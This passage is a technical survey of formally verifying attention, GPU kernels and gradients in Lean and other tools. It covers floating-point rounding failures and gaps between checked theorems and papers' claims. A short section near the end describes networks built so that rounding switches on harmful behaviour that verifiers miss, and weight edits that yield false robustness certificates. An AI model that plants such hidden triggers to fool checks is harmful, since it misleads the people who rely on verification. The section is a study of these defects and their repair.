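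George and colleagues prove that reverse-mode differentiation, the method that training software uses to compute gradients, is correct for every graph whose operations have correct derivative rules. They also prove that the rules are correct for scaled dot-product attention, unmasked multi-head attention and the sublayers of a post-norm transformer. They say that their work does not cover causally masked decoder blocks or complete GPT and vision transformer stacks.

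A TorchLean program also has to be translated into the graph. Lean has checked that this translation preserves meaning for a restricted class of forward computations, but a theorem for arbitrary TorchLean programs remains future work. The graph can't contain a branch that depends on the data, so in the padding example the mask would have to be part of the graph for every batch, which would remove the problem.

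For speed, TorchLean can call code written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for its processors. Lean sees such a function as `opaque`, meaning that it has a type but no definition that a proof could use. TorchLean attaches a named assumption to each one:

cuda(x) ≈ the operation's defined 32-bit result on x

The assumption also specifies the shapes, number format, memory layout and order of summation for which it should hold. Tests support it, but Lean doesn't prove it. A theorem about the graph therefore applies to a run on a GPU only if the assumption holds for every native operation in that run.

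### How FlashAttention computes softmax in blocks

FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a widely used way to compute attention in one fused kernel. For 100,000 tokens, a single head has 10 billion scores, which would take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. FlashAttention never stores them all. It processes the keys in blocks and keeps only three quantities for each query:

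- m, the largest score so far
- ℓ, the sum of exp(sⱼ − m) over the keys so far
- u, the sum of exp(sⱼ − m)vⱼ over the same keys

After the last block, the output is u/ℓ. The difficulty is that a later block may contain a larger score, which changes m after the program has already used the old value. To merge two blocks with summaries (m₁, ℓ₁, u₁) and (m₂, ℓ₂, u₂), let m be the larger of m₁ and m₂ and rescale both sums:

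ℓ = exp(m₁ − m)ℓ₁ + exp(m₂ − m)ℓ₂

u = exp(m₁ − m)u₁ + exp(m₂ − m)u₂

The running example has scores 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and values (1, 2), (3, 4) and (2, −1). Here the first two keys are in one block and the third is in another.

| | m | ℓ | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0.2 | 1.819 | (3.819, 5.637) |
| Second block | 0.5 | 1 | (2, −1) |
| First block, rescaled by exp(−0.3) = 0.741 | 0.5 | 1.347 | (2.829, 4.176) |
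| Merged | 0.5 | 2.347 | (4.829, 3.176) |

Dividing (4.829, 3.176) by 2.347 gives (2.057, 1.353), the same output as ordinary attention.

The proof is short. For any key in the first block,

exp(m₁ − m) · exp(sⱼ − m₁) = exp(sⱼ − m)

so rescaling turns every old term into the term that the program would have computed if it had known m from the start. The same holds for the second block. After any number of merges, ℓ and u are therefore the full sums with one common m, and shift invariance shows that u/ℓ is the softmax average.

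This argument works for any number m, not only the maximum. An equivalence proof over the reals would therefore also hold for a kernel that never subtracts the maximum and overflows on large scores.

Forgetting to rescale, by contrast, gives the wrong output even in exact real arithmetic. In the example, the output would be (2.064, 1.645). The attention weights would be 0.290, 0.355 and 0.355, which still sum to one, so a normalization check would not detect the bug.

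### What TorchLean's FlashAttention theorem covers

TorchLean has a theorem that its FlashAttention operator equals ordinary masked attention for every block size, and a matching theorem for the gradient. Both sides of each equation are specifications in Lean. George and colleagues say that the theorem does not verify any CUDA file, block schedule or compiled kernel. They check the CUDA version by comparing its results with those of attention computed in separate steps.

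The theorem may not cover the block algorithm either. In the printed schematic listing, the definition of the fused operator takes the block sizes as an argument, ignores them and calls ordinary attention. The proof is `rfl`, which works because the two sides are equal by definition. Such a theorem justifies replacing the separate steps of attention with the fused operator in a graph. But it does not include rescaling, so proving it would not reveal that a block algorithm omitted this step.

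A theorem about the algorithm itself would include the merging step. For the denominators, it can take this form:

```lean
theorem merge_blocks {ι κ : Type} [Fintype ι] [Fintype κ]
    (s : ι → ℝ) (t : κ → ℝ) (m₁ m₂ m : ℝ) :
    Real.exp (m₁ - m) * (∑ i, Real.exp (s i - m₁))
      + Real.exp (m₂ - m) * (∑ j, Real.exp (t j - m₂))
    = (∑ i, Real.exp (s i - m)) + (∑ j, Real.exp (t j - m)) := by
  sorry
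```

The proof needs only the rule for multiplying a sum by a constant and the rule exp(a)exp(b) = exp(a + b), both in Mathlib. A full theorem would also need the same statement for u and an induction over the blocks.

### Printing compiler input from a proved gradient

The online book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* starts from the mathematics and generates the code. Its main theorems are about gradients. Suppose training software knows how the loss changes with each output of a layer, and call these numbers dy. The backward pass must turn them into the corresponding numbers for the inputs:

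dxᵢ = Σⱼ (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ) · dyⱼ

The book proves 48 theorems of this kind, for single operations, for layers such as multi-head attention, and for whole networks including a vision transformer. This covers more than TorchLean's list, which does not include the complete stack. An audit of 421 theorems in the project found that they use only Lean's three standard axioms, and comparator rechecked 49 of the theorems in a separate process.

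A correct gradient formula doesn't guarantee correct code, because a code generator can still multiply along the wrong axis or drop a term. The book's generator therefore doesn't write text directly. It first builds a Lean object that describes the computation, and two functions then use this object:

- One function assigns the object a mathematical meaning. A "bridge theorem" proves that this meaning equals the proved gradient.
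- The other prints the object as StableHLO, a text format that machine learning compilers accept, with one operation for each part of the object.

For a fully connected layer, the object contains one multiplication of dy by the weight matrix, which the printer turns into one `dot_general` instruction. If the generator chose the wrong axis, the bridge theorem would be false and Lean would reject its proof. The method now covers whole training steps, including the weight update, for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

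The bridge theorem for attention holds at every input because softmax is smooth. For ReLU, it assumes that no input is exactly zero.

Neither the printer nor IREE, the compiler that reads its output, has been proved correct. Proving the printer correct would require a formal definition of what StableHLO text means, and *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* notes that none exists. Tests cover both steps. The compiled programs agree with an independent NumPy calculation to about one part in a million, and the attention gradient agrees with JAX's to within one or two units in the last binary digit of the loss. This is good evidence for the tested inputs and sizes, but an error that appears only with other shapes could still go undetected.

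### Comparing two GPU kernels

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that checks code close to what the GPU runs. Volta takes two kernels in PTX and tries to prove that they compute the same function. Usually one is a simple reference version and the other is an optimized one.

Checking that a program matches the theorem is harder than comparing formulas when the program uses multiple threads. If one thread writes to a memory cell and another reads it with no barrier in between, the result can depend on which goes first. Tests can easily miss this kind of error, called a data race, because a given processor may happen to run the threads in a harmless order every time.

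Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers:

1. It runs one thread until it reaches a barrier, then the next thread, and so on, recording which thread reads or writes each memory cell.
2. If two threads conflict, it reports a race. If the threads block each other forever, it reports a deadlock.
3. Otherwise it ends up with a formula for every output in terms of the input symbols.
4. It compares the two kernels' formulas.

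The first step tries only one order of execution. This is enough because if one order finishes without a race, every order gives the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues checked this theorem in Agda, another proof assistant.

For two scores x and y with maximum M, the simple kernel gives the first weight as eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), and the running-maximum kernel gives e^(x−M)/(e^(x−M) + e^(y−M)). Volta can compare the fractions by cross-multiplying:

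eˣ · (e^(x−M) + e^(y−M)) = e^(2x−M) + e^(x+y−M)

e^(x−M) · (eˣ + eʸ) = e^(2x−M) + e^(x+y−M)

Both products have the same terms, so the weights are equal. Volta can treat M as another symbol because the equation holds for any M. In general, it writes the difference between two formulas as a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of other polynomials. Once it has combined the terms with equal exponents, the sum is zero for all inputs only if every coefficient is zero. Z3, a general-purpose solver, failed on even a single output of each FlashAttention kernel.

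Volta proved that three FlashAttention kernels matched the reference kernel. Two of the three used tensor cores, the processor's specialized hardware for matrix multiplication. Each proof took 158 to 163 seconds. The attention tests used one head with 16 queries, 512 keys and 64-dimensional vectors. The reference kernel used a single thread, and the optimized kernels used 128. In separate tests, Volta proved that skipping masked blocks is equivalent to computing them and then applying a causal mask, which took 4 to 12 seconds per kernel.

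These proofs require all sizes to be fixed, so a proof for 512 keys does not cover 513. Volta compares only the first block of threads in each kernel. In the attention tests that block computed the whole head, but a larger kernel might handle its last block differently, for example when the sequence length isn't a multiple of the block size. Volta doesn't support asynchronous operations, and it treats all values as real numbers. Its proof that the comparison always gives an answer does not cover exponentials inside exponentials. Two consecutive attention layers produce such formulas, so the method suits single kernels better than whole models.

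### Lean proofs for AI-written kernels

AI systems now write many GPU kernels, faster than experts can review them. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write the correctness proofs as well, and Lean to check them. The theorem for each kernel is that, for every input of the declared shapes, the kernel finishes without a fault and its output equals that of a PyTorch reference.

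Before any kernel arrives, people review a Lean model of the processor and a definition of each instruction, which the researchers have compared with real hardware on random inputs. A fixed program then translates the kernel's text into this model. To check the translation, another program prints the result back as text, which must match the original byte for byte. Three proofs follow:

- No two threads conflict over a memory cell between barriers.
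- The kernel's instructions are equivalent to a structured program with loops, which an agent has written because it is easier to reason about.
- The structured program computes the same result as the PyTorch reference.

Lean rejects any wrong proof, and no agent chooses the final theorem. LARK's number system includes −∞, the usual starting value for a running maximum. Sadek and Yilmaz could not certify the stabilized version of their pooling function because of this value. LARK treats any operation that would produce NaN as a fault, so it can't certify a kernel that computes −∞ − (−∞) when the first block of keys is fully masked.

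On twelve single-operation tasks, the best of four smaller AI models proved ten kernels in PTX, nine in CUDA and ten in HIP, the language for AMD processors. On five harder tasks in PTX, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels, including FlashAttention. The FlashAttention proof took 172.5 million input tokens and 2.8 million output tokens, so LARK needs far more computation than Volta, but anyone can recheck the finished proof in Lean without an AI model.

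Zhang and colleagues also introduced one error into each of 42 copies of verified kernels, and LARK rejected all of them. Lean should never accept a proof of a false statement, so the experiment mainly tests whether the theorem is strong enough to rule out incorrect kernels.

They then tried LARK on ten kernels from widely used open-source projects, after small changes to make the kernels fit the tool. LARK verified nine, including a minimal FlashAttention kernel. In the tenth, a softmax kernel, it found a data race in which one thread reads a cell while another writes to it. The program discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless and tests would not reveal it. In nine of the ten kernels, the changes included one that affects the kernel's meaning, such as using 32-bit indices in place of 64-bit ones. The theorems therefore apply to the adapted kernels, and an overflow in an original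 kernel's index arithmetic would need separate analysis.

LARK assumes every kernel has unlimited memory, so its proofs don't rule out writes past the end of an array. Volta does check memory bounds. While verifying an AI-written convolution kernel, it found reads past the end of an array. These reads caused no visible error on the three generations of NVIDIA processor tested.

### What each project leaves to trust

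All of these results also depend on the hardware and on the software that produces the final machine code. The table lists the other parts of each trusted base.

| Project | What it establishes | What supports it | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, Emerge | two implementations of a model compute the same function | a solver for some rules, random tests for others | the captured graphs, every rule with only tests behind it, and the fused kernels |
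| George and colleagues, TorchLean | properties of a graph, and equality of two attention specifications | Lean | native code and any translation outside the proved class |
| *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* | the object behind the printed code computes the exact gradient over the reals | Lean | the printer, the meaning of StableHLO text, the IREE compiler and the rounding |
| Driscoll and colleagues, Volta | two PTX kernels agree at fixed sizes, over the reals | Volta, with an Agda proof that the order of execution doesn't matter | Volta's own code, its model of PTX, the reference kernel and the thread blocks it doesn't compare |
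| Zhang and colleagues, LARK | a kernel matches a PyTorch reference, over the reals | Lean | the processor model, a pencil-and-paper argument that race-free threads can run one after another, the Lean version of the reference, and the program that launches the kernel |

LARK's theorem relates a particular compiled kernel to a Lean definition of the PyTorch operation, while TorchLean's theorems about masks and normalization use a different Lean definition of attention. If someone proved that the two definitions agree, TorchLean's theorems would also apply to LARK's kernel, at least over the reals. The proof should be short, because both definitions express the same formula.

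The code that connects the kernels would still be unproved. A language model runs many kernels for each token, and ordinary software chooses each kernel, allocates memory and passes the mask. The PyTorch bug in which multi-head attention ignored a request for causal masking was in such code, and proofs about the individual kernels would not have caught it.

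## Do theorems about real numbers hold under rounding?

Theorems about real-valued attention do not hold exactly under rounding. Computers round the result of almost every operation, and this can break normalization, monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity. In 32-bit arithmetic with well-written software, the errors are usually tiny. In 16-bit formats they can be large enough to make training fail. Theorems can bound rounding errors, but the bounds for whole networks are often far too loose to be useful.

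### Three number formats

A floating-point number has the form ±m · 2ᵉ, where m is a p-bit whole number and p is fixed for each format. Rounding a result to the nearest such number introduces a relative error of at most u = 2⁻ᵖ, called the unit roundoff, unless the result is extremely large or small. *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) lists p and u for three common formats. Bfloat16 has almost the same range as float32 (single precision) but only a third as many bits of precision.

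| Format | p | u | exp(s) overflows above | exp(s) rounds to zero below | A running sum of ones stalls at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 88.7 | −92.9 | 256 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 11.1 | −17.3 | 2,048 |
| float32 | 24 | 0.00000006 | 88.7 | −104.0 | 16,777,216 |

### How normalization fails

A naive softmax takes exponentials of the raw scores. With scores of 89 and 0 in float32, the first exponential overflows to infinity, so the first weight is infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. With two scores of 88.5, each exponential is finite but their sum overflows. Each weight is then a finite number divided by infinity, which is zero, so the weights sum to zero.

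Subtracting the largest score prevents this overflow. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) concludes that the shifted formula is about as accurate as the unshifted one. But the exponentials of very low scores can still underflow. In float16, a key whose score is 18 below the maximum gets a weight of exactly zero, although softmax weights over the real numbers are always positive.

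Rounding can also stop a long sum from growing. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. The exact sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Each further 1 is lost in the same way, so the sum stays at 256. *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation* (2026) uses the term "absorption" for one such lost addition and "total stagnation" for a sum that has stopped growing.

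For 1,000 equal scores, every shifted exponential is 1 and the denominator should be 1,000. If software kept the sum in bfloat16, the denominator would be 256, each weight would be 1/256, and the weights would add up to about 3.9. If every value vector were v, their weighted average would be about 3.9v.

GPU kernels avoid this by adding in a more precise format. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025), FlashAttention with bfloat16 inputs adds the products of weights and values in float32 and rounds only the result to bfloat16. With a float32 denominator of 1,000, each weight in the example is 0.001, and the weights total about 0.9995 after they are rounded to bfloat16.

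Tensor cores don't follow the ordinary rules of float32 addition. *Hawkeye* (2026) tested NVIDIA's Hopper tensor cores and found that they add 16 products and the previous total in one step, with 25 bits of internal precision, and then round toward zero. The previous generation used 24 bits. A proof that assumes rounding to the nearest value after every addition therefore describes a different computation.

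### How monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity fail

The theorem that a higher score gets a strictly higher weight can fail under rounding. In bfloat16, exp(−0.001) rounds to 1, so scores of 0 and −0.001 both get a weight of 0.5. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so within a row a higher score still never gets a lower weight, provided that the software's exponential function never decreases as its input increases.

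Shift invariance also fails. Scores of 1000, 1000.2 and 1000.5 should give the same weights as 0, 0.2 and 0.5, but bfloat16 numbers near 1000 are 4 apart, so all three scores round to 1000 and each key gets a weight of 1/3.

Raising a key's score can even lower its weight. Suppose the first two scores are 0 and −4.15625, and the software performs every step in bfloat16, adding the exponentials in order:

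| Third score | Its exponential | Denominator | Its weight | Its weight in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0078125 | 0.9922 | 2 | 0.4961 | 0.4942 |
| −0.00390625 | 0.9961 | 2.0156 | 0.4941 | 0.4951 |

The exponential rises by 0.4%, but the denominator rises by 0.8% because it rounds down the first time and up the second, so their ratio falls. A similar reversal can occur in float32, in about the eighth decimal place.

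Lipschitz continuity fails because rounding creates jumps. The halfway point between the neighbouring bfloat16 numbers 1 and 1.0078125 is 1.00390625. In a finer format, two inputs just below and just above it can be arbitrarily close, but they round to values 0.0078125 apart. Murray (2026) concludes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that increasing the Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding errors. A correct bound needs a separate term for them.

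Rounded addition also depends on the order of the terms. In bfloat16, adding from left to right, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 but 1 + 1 + 256 gives 258. Over the real numbers, reordering the input tokens of unmasked self-attention without positional information reorders its outputs in the same way. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that floating-point transformers can violate this symmetry.

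### Two ways to prove something anyway

A bit-level model defines exactly which bits every operation returns. A rounding-error model keeps the real numbers and assumes only that each result has a small relative error. In Lean, the second kind can take this form:

```lean
structure FloatModel where
  rnd : ℝ → ℝ
  u : ℝ
  rel_error : ∀ x : ℝ, |rnd x - x| ≤ u * |x|
```

This model is enough to prove a version of the normalization theorem that accounts for rounding. Let n be the number of keys and S the exact sum of the computed exponentials.

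1. Each of the n − 1 additions multiplies the running total by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. All terms are nonnegative, so the computed denominator lies between (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹S and (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹S.
2. Each division multiplies its weight by another factor between 1 − u and 1 + u.
3. The exact total of the computed weights therefore lies between (1 − u)/(1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ and (1 + u)/(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹.

Errors in the exponential function don't affect this bound, because the numerators and the denominator use the same computed exponentials. For 1,000 keys in float32, the total is within 0.00006 of one. If the sum is in bfloat16, the bounds are about 0.02 and 50, a range that includes the total of 3.9 from the earlier example but is too wide to be very informative.

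Float32 satisfies the assumption only when the exact result is neither too large nor too close to zero, so a theorem that relies on it doesn't rule out overflow. A bit-level model can represent overflow because its values include infinities and NaNs.

TorchLean has both kinds of model. Lean's proof kernel doesn't support reasoning about Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, so George and colleagues wrote IEEE32Exec, a bit-level model of float32 defined entirely in Lean. It includes infinities, NaNs, negative zero and the very small numbers below the normal range. Their rounding-error model computes each operation over the reals and then rounds the result. For each operation, a lemma bounds how much the error can grow, and an induction over the graph combines these lemmas.

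A theorem connects the two models. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, minimum and maximum, it has the form

value(x ⊕ y) = round(value(x) + value(y))

where ⊕ is the bit-level operation, shown here for addition. The theorem requires every result to be finite. It also extends to expressions built from these operations, so an error bound proved in the rounding model applies to a finite run of the bit-level program.

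Softmax also needs the exponential, which is not on this list. The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies addition and division exactly but leaves functions such as exp largely to software libraries, so two compliant systems can return different results for exp. TorchLean defines its own version of exp for the bit-level model, so a theorem about another system's softmax needs an assumption about the accuracy of that system's exp.

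Hardware results may also differ from the bit-level model, IEEE32Exec, because compilers may reorder sums, merge a multiplication with an addition or replace very small numbers with zero. George and colleagues explicitly assume that the hardware matches the model (`RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`). Running everything in IEEE32Exec would avoid this assumption but is much slower. One stage of a neural-controller experiment took about 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch.

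### A proved error budget and a measured one

*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* uses a rounding-error model to bound the effect of float32 on a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network has no attention and maps 784 pixel values through two layers of 512 units to 10 logits. The theorems cover every order of summation, because the compiler may reorder sums, and they explicitly assume how accurate exp is.

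The theorems assume that no weight exceeds 0.6 in absolute value. This held in a training run that reached 97.8% accuracy, where the largest weight was 0.52. The measurements compared float32 with the more precise 64-bit format.

| Error in | Proved bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| output logits | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
| gradient of the loss with respect to the output logits | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| one training update of a last-layer weight | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

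The proved bound for the output logits is about 300 million times the measured error. It is too loose to show that rounding leaves the predicted digit unchanged, because that would require a margin in the thousands.

A rough calculation shows where the 5,100 comes from. If every pixel is 1, every weight is 0.6 and every unit is active, the values can grow as follows:

- after the first layer, 784 × 0.6 ≈ 470
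- after the second, 470 × 512 × 0.6 ≈ 145,000
- after the third, 145,000 × 512 × 0.6 ≈ 44 million

The relative rounding error is at most about (784 + 512 + 512) × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.00011. Multiplying it by 44 million gives about 4,800, close to the proved bound. But the weights of a trained classifier aren't all 0.6. Positive and negative weights largely cancel, and so do the rounding errors. If 512 terms of similar size had random signs, their sum would typically be about √512, or 23, times the size of one term, instead of 512 times. A bound based only on the size of the weights can't account for this cancellation at any layer, and the overestimate multiplies from layer to layer.

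ReLU's forward computation involves no rounding, but its gradient depends on whether its input is positive, so a rounding error in the input could switch the gradient on or off. The theorems require every input to be further from zero than the possible rounding error. Rounding did not change the sign of any of the 29.5 million inputs measured.

### Error growth in transformers

Worst-case bounds on rounding error also grow with depth in a transformer, much as products of Lipschitz constants do, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives and adds its own.

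The size of the query-key product matters because rounding errors are relative, while softmax depends on absolute differences between scores. Rounding a query and a key to bfloat16 changes each coordinate by up to one part in 256. If the terms of their dot product, after division by √d, have absolute values that add up to 100, the score can change by about 0.78. By the tanh(ε/2) bound discussed earlier for compressed keys, changes of this size could move up to 37% of a query's attention. If the absolute values add up to only 1, the limit is about 0.4%.

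Softmax adds errors too. In the rounding-error model, if each computed exponential has a relative error of at most u, each weight has a relative error of at most about (n + 2)u for n keys. In float32, this bound is about 0.00006 for 1,000 keys. Subtracting the maximum score also introduces rounding errors. But according to *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), softmax computed this way still damps errors in the scores when nearly all the attention is on one key.

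### When rounding ruins a training run

For more than two years, users reported that training GPT-2 with FlashAttention in bfloat16 could run normally for several thousand steps before the loss suddenly exploded. Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model and traced it to one kind of rounding error in the second layer.

1. Several keys tie for a query's highest score. After the kernel subtracts that maximum, their exponentials are all exactly 1.
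2. The products of these weights with the values are therefore the values themselves. In the affected coordinates, most values are negative. Adding two of them can produce a number with one bit too many for bfloat16, so the result has to round.
3. Smaller terms in the sum turn apparent ties into cases that round away from zero. In one addition, −4.7040 became −4.7188. Errors of this kind make the output consistently too negative.
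4. During the backward pass, the software multiplies the output by its gradient, which is also negative in these coordinates. The resulting errors are mostly positive, so they don't cancel.
5. The errors push the query matrix in nearly the same direction at many tokens and training steps. Its norm grows until the loss explodes.

Experiments support this explanation. Using ordinary attention only in the second layer stopped the failure, and so did using float32 only for the product of unnormalized weights and values. Training also failed when the keys were processed in a single block, so splitting them into blocks was not the cause.

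The proposed fix changes only the number subtracted from the scores. If several keys tie for a positive maximum m, the kernel subtracts βm instead of m, with β between 2 and 8. If the tied maximum is negative, it subtracts 0. Both choices keep every exponential below 1. Training a small GPT-2 model with this change for 600,000 steps did not produce the explosion.

Because of shift invariance, the original and modified kernels are equivalent over the reals, so a proof of that equivalence couldn't show that one of them makes training fail. The fix also has a numerical limit. With β = 2 and a tied maximum of 110, every exponential would be at most exp(−110), which rounds to zero even in float32. Qiu and Yao studied one failure in GPT-2 models and say other architectures and 8-bit formats need separate analysis.

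### Certificates that rounding defeats

Rounding can also invalidate a proof about one trained network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated this with MIPVerify, a verifier supposed to decide every robustness question exactly. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then made small random changes to a nearby image until rounding errors in PyTorch changed its predicted class. This worked for classifiers of digits and of small colour photographs. Different PyTorch implementations of the same layer round differently, so each one needed its own search.

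More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks whose behaviour depends on where they run. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in float32, so a network can use such a sum to switch on harmful behaviour absent from the real-valued model. The paper's attacks misled every verifier tested.

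Murray tested the certifier that has a machine-checked Dafny proof. The certifier computes its Lipschitz bounds in exact arithmetic, and its proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. A search found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found no counterexamples at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

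An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Over the reals, these changes almost cancel. But in float32, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the useful signal loses most of its precision. The model still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found another image within the radius that the model classified differently. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 model produced 370 false certificates.

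To repair the method, Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-valued margin and adds two error terms. An input x is certified at radius r if, for every other class,

computed margin at x > L · r + E(x) + E(ball)

Here E(x) bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E(ball) bounds it at every input within distance r. E(x) is necessary because the computed margin at x already contains an error. Before using these bounds, the certifier checks layer by layer that no value can overflow.

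The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It certified nearly as many correctly classified images as before on most of the ordinary models, but not on CIFAR-10. Rocq has checked the theory, with some standard facts about matrix norms taken as axioms, but the program that produces the certificates is unverified Python. The theory covers feedforward networks with activations that involve no rounding, such as ReLU. Extending it to attention would require error bounds for the exponential, the division and the products of computed values.

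## Does a checked theorem say what its authors report?

A checked theorem does not always match the paper's description of it. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, but Lean does not check that description. A definition can differ from the real operation, a hypothesis can be false for real models, a statement can be trivially true, and the paper can claim more than the theorem proves. Recent papers about transformers contain examples of all four problems.

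The names in a Lean file don't affect what it proves. Suppose someone defines a function called `softmax` that ignores the scores and gives each of n keys the weight 1/n. The theorem `softmax_sum_eq_one` would still be true, and the proof kernel would accept a proof of it. Only a person who reads the definition would notice that the theorem is about a plain average.

### What one paper checked

*Power law graph attention* documents the boundary between proof and prose unusually well. It studies a variant of attention that computes scores as qᵀGk/√d, where a small network generates the matrix G from the queries. After training, G hardly changes from one input to another, so software can compute it once and reuse it. An appendix lists what Lean checked and what it did not. Some of the entries are:

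| Topic | Checked in Lean | Left in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | positive weights, row sums, shift invariance, convex hull | the Lipschitz bound, and masks that use a finite constant |
| Layer normalization | exact scale invariance if ε = 0 | the error if ε > 0, and the Lipschitz constant |
| The network that generates G | Lipschitz constants multiply when maps are composed | whether the trained parts shrink differences |
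| Causality | statements about an abstract decoder | the actual decoder |

The missing Lipschitz bound matters because the paper's estimate of the error from reusing G depends on it. A reader who knew only that Lean had checked the softmax file could easily assume the file included this bound.

### Definitions that differ from the real operation

Layer normalization divides by √(variance + ε). Lean checked the version with ε = 0, where multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves the normalized result unchanged. The released models use ε = 10⁻⁶, so scaling a vector can change the result. For example, the vector (10⁻⁴, −10⁻⁴) has normalized coordinates ±0.0995, and doubling the vector changes them to ±0.1961.

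The difference affects the paper's argument. Part of that argument analyses certain rows after dividing them by the length of the input, but the model normalizes the undivided rows. The two would give the same result if ε were 0. In a released model, the typical discrepancy was 0.05%, but it exceeded 2% in about one row in six, and the largest was over 400%.

A larger mismatch appears in the work of Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*. The paper concerns belief propagation, an algorithm that estimates the probabilities of related yes-or-no statements by repeatedly combining the beliefs of neighbouring ones. The main theorem is that one pass through a transformer with sigmoid activations is one round of a weighted form of this algorithm. In that theorem, the feed-forward network combines two beliefs m₀ and m₁ into

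σ(w₀ · logodds(m₀) + w₁ · logodds(m₁) + b)

where logodds(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and σ, the sigmoid function, is its inverse.

But the paper's background section defines the feed-forward network as σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), which contains no log-odds. No fixed weights can make the two formulas agree for all beliefs when w₀ or w₁ is nonzero. The inner sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ stays within a fixed range, while the log-odds of a belief grow without limit as the belief approaches 1. The theorem therefore describes a layer that takes the log-odds of its inputs first, unlike an ordinary sigmoid network.

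### Hypotheses that real models do not meet

In *Power law graph attention*, the network that generates G passes each row through eight units in turn. The paper offers a conditional explanation of why G barely depends on the input. If every unit has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, with κ < 1, then the eight units together multiply differences between rows by at most κ⁸. With κ = 0.5, the differences would shrink at least 256-fold.

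The author then measured the derivatives of the units in a released model. Their norms had a median of 0.47 but reached 20.8. A single norm above 1 refutes the hypothesis, so it is false for this model.

The conclusion may still be true. At the sampled rows, the derivative of all eight units together was never larger than 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. Even if every unit had the median value of 0.47, the theorem would guarantee only a factor of about 0.0024. Contraction this strong must come from how the units combine, which a product of separate constants leaves out. *Power law graph attention* reports this measurement, without which a reader might have thought the theorem explained the contraction.

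Basu (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, studies how errors from compressing a model's weights spread through its layers. If each layer multiplies the relative error by at most ρ, where ρ < 1, and adds at most c, the error never exceeds c/(1 − ρ), however many layers there are. For ρ = 0.96, the largest value measured in GPT-2 Small, this bound is 25c.

Of the five models tested, only GPT-2 Small reduced the relative error at every measured transition between layers. The error increased at 14 of 31 transitions in Mistral-7B and 17 of 35 in Qwen3-8B. Meeting the hypothesis didn't protect GPT-2 Small's quality. When Basu set half of the weights to zero, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose 120-fold in GPT-2 Small and only 11-fold in Mistral-7B.

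### Statements that are true for trivial reasons

A causal model's output at one position should not depend on later tokens. *Power law graph attention* expresses this as a comparison: row r of the output for a whole text should equal row r of the output for the text cut off after position r. In Lean, a direct version can take this form:

```lean
def RowsAgree {Token Row : Type} (F : List Token → List Row) : Prop :=
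  ∀ (x : List Token) (r : ℕ), r < x.length →
    (F x)[r]? = (F (x.take (r + 1)))[r]?
```

theorem empty_decoder {Token Row : Type} :
    RowsAgree (fun _ : List Token => ([] : List Row)) := by
  intro x r h
  rfl
```

The notation `[r]?` returns row r if it exists and `none` if it doesn't. Lean counts rows from zero, so `x.take (r + 1)` keeps everything up to and including position r. The theorem is about a decoder that returns an empty list for every text. Both sides of the comparison are `none`, so this useless decoder passes the comparison. The paper's Lean code also requires the decoder to return one row per token, and keeps the empty decoder as a proved example of why the comparison alone is not enough.

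The same Lean file contains a theorem, `online_causal`, which states that if two texts agree on their first t tokens, running the decoder on just those t tokens gives the same result for both. This is true of every function, because the two inputs are identical. The theorem correctly describes generation one token at a time, when later tokens don't exist yet, but it is much weaker than the property a causal mask provides in an ordinary transformer.

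The difference matters for this architecture because the matrix G depends on every token supplied, so a later token can influence earlier rows even though the mask blocks it from the attention average. Someone who relied on the name `online_causal` would expect changes to later tokens to leave the output logits at earlier positions unchanged. In one released model, none of the 2,048,000 compared logits changed, but in an earlier release, 74.5% did.

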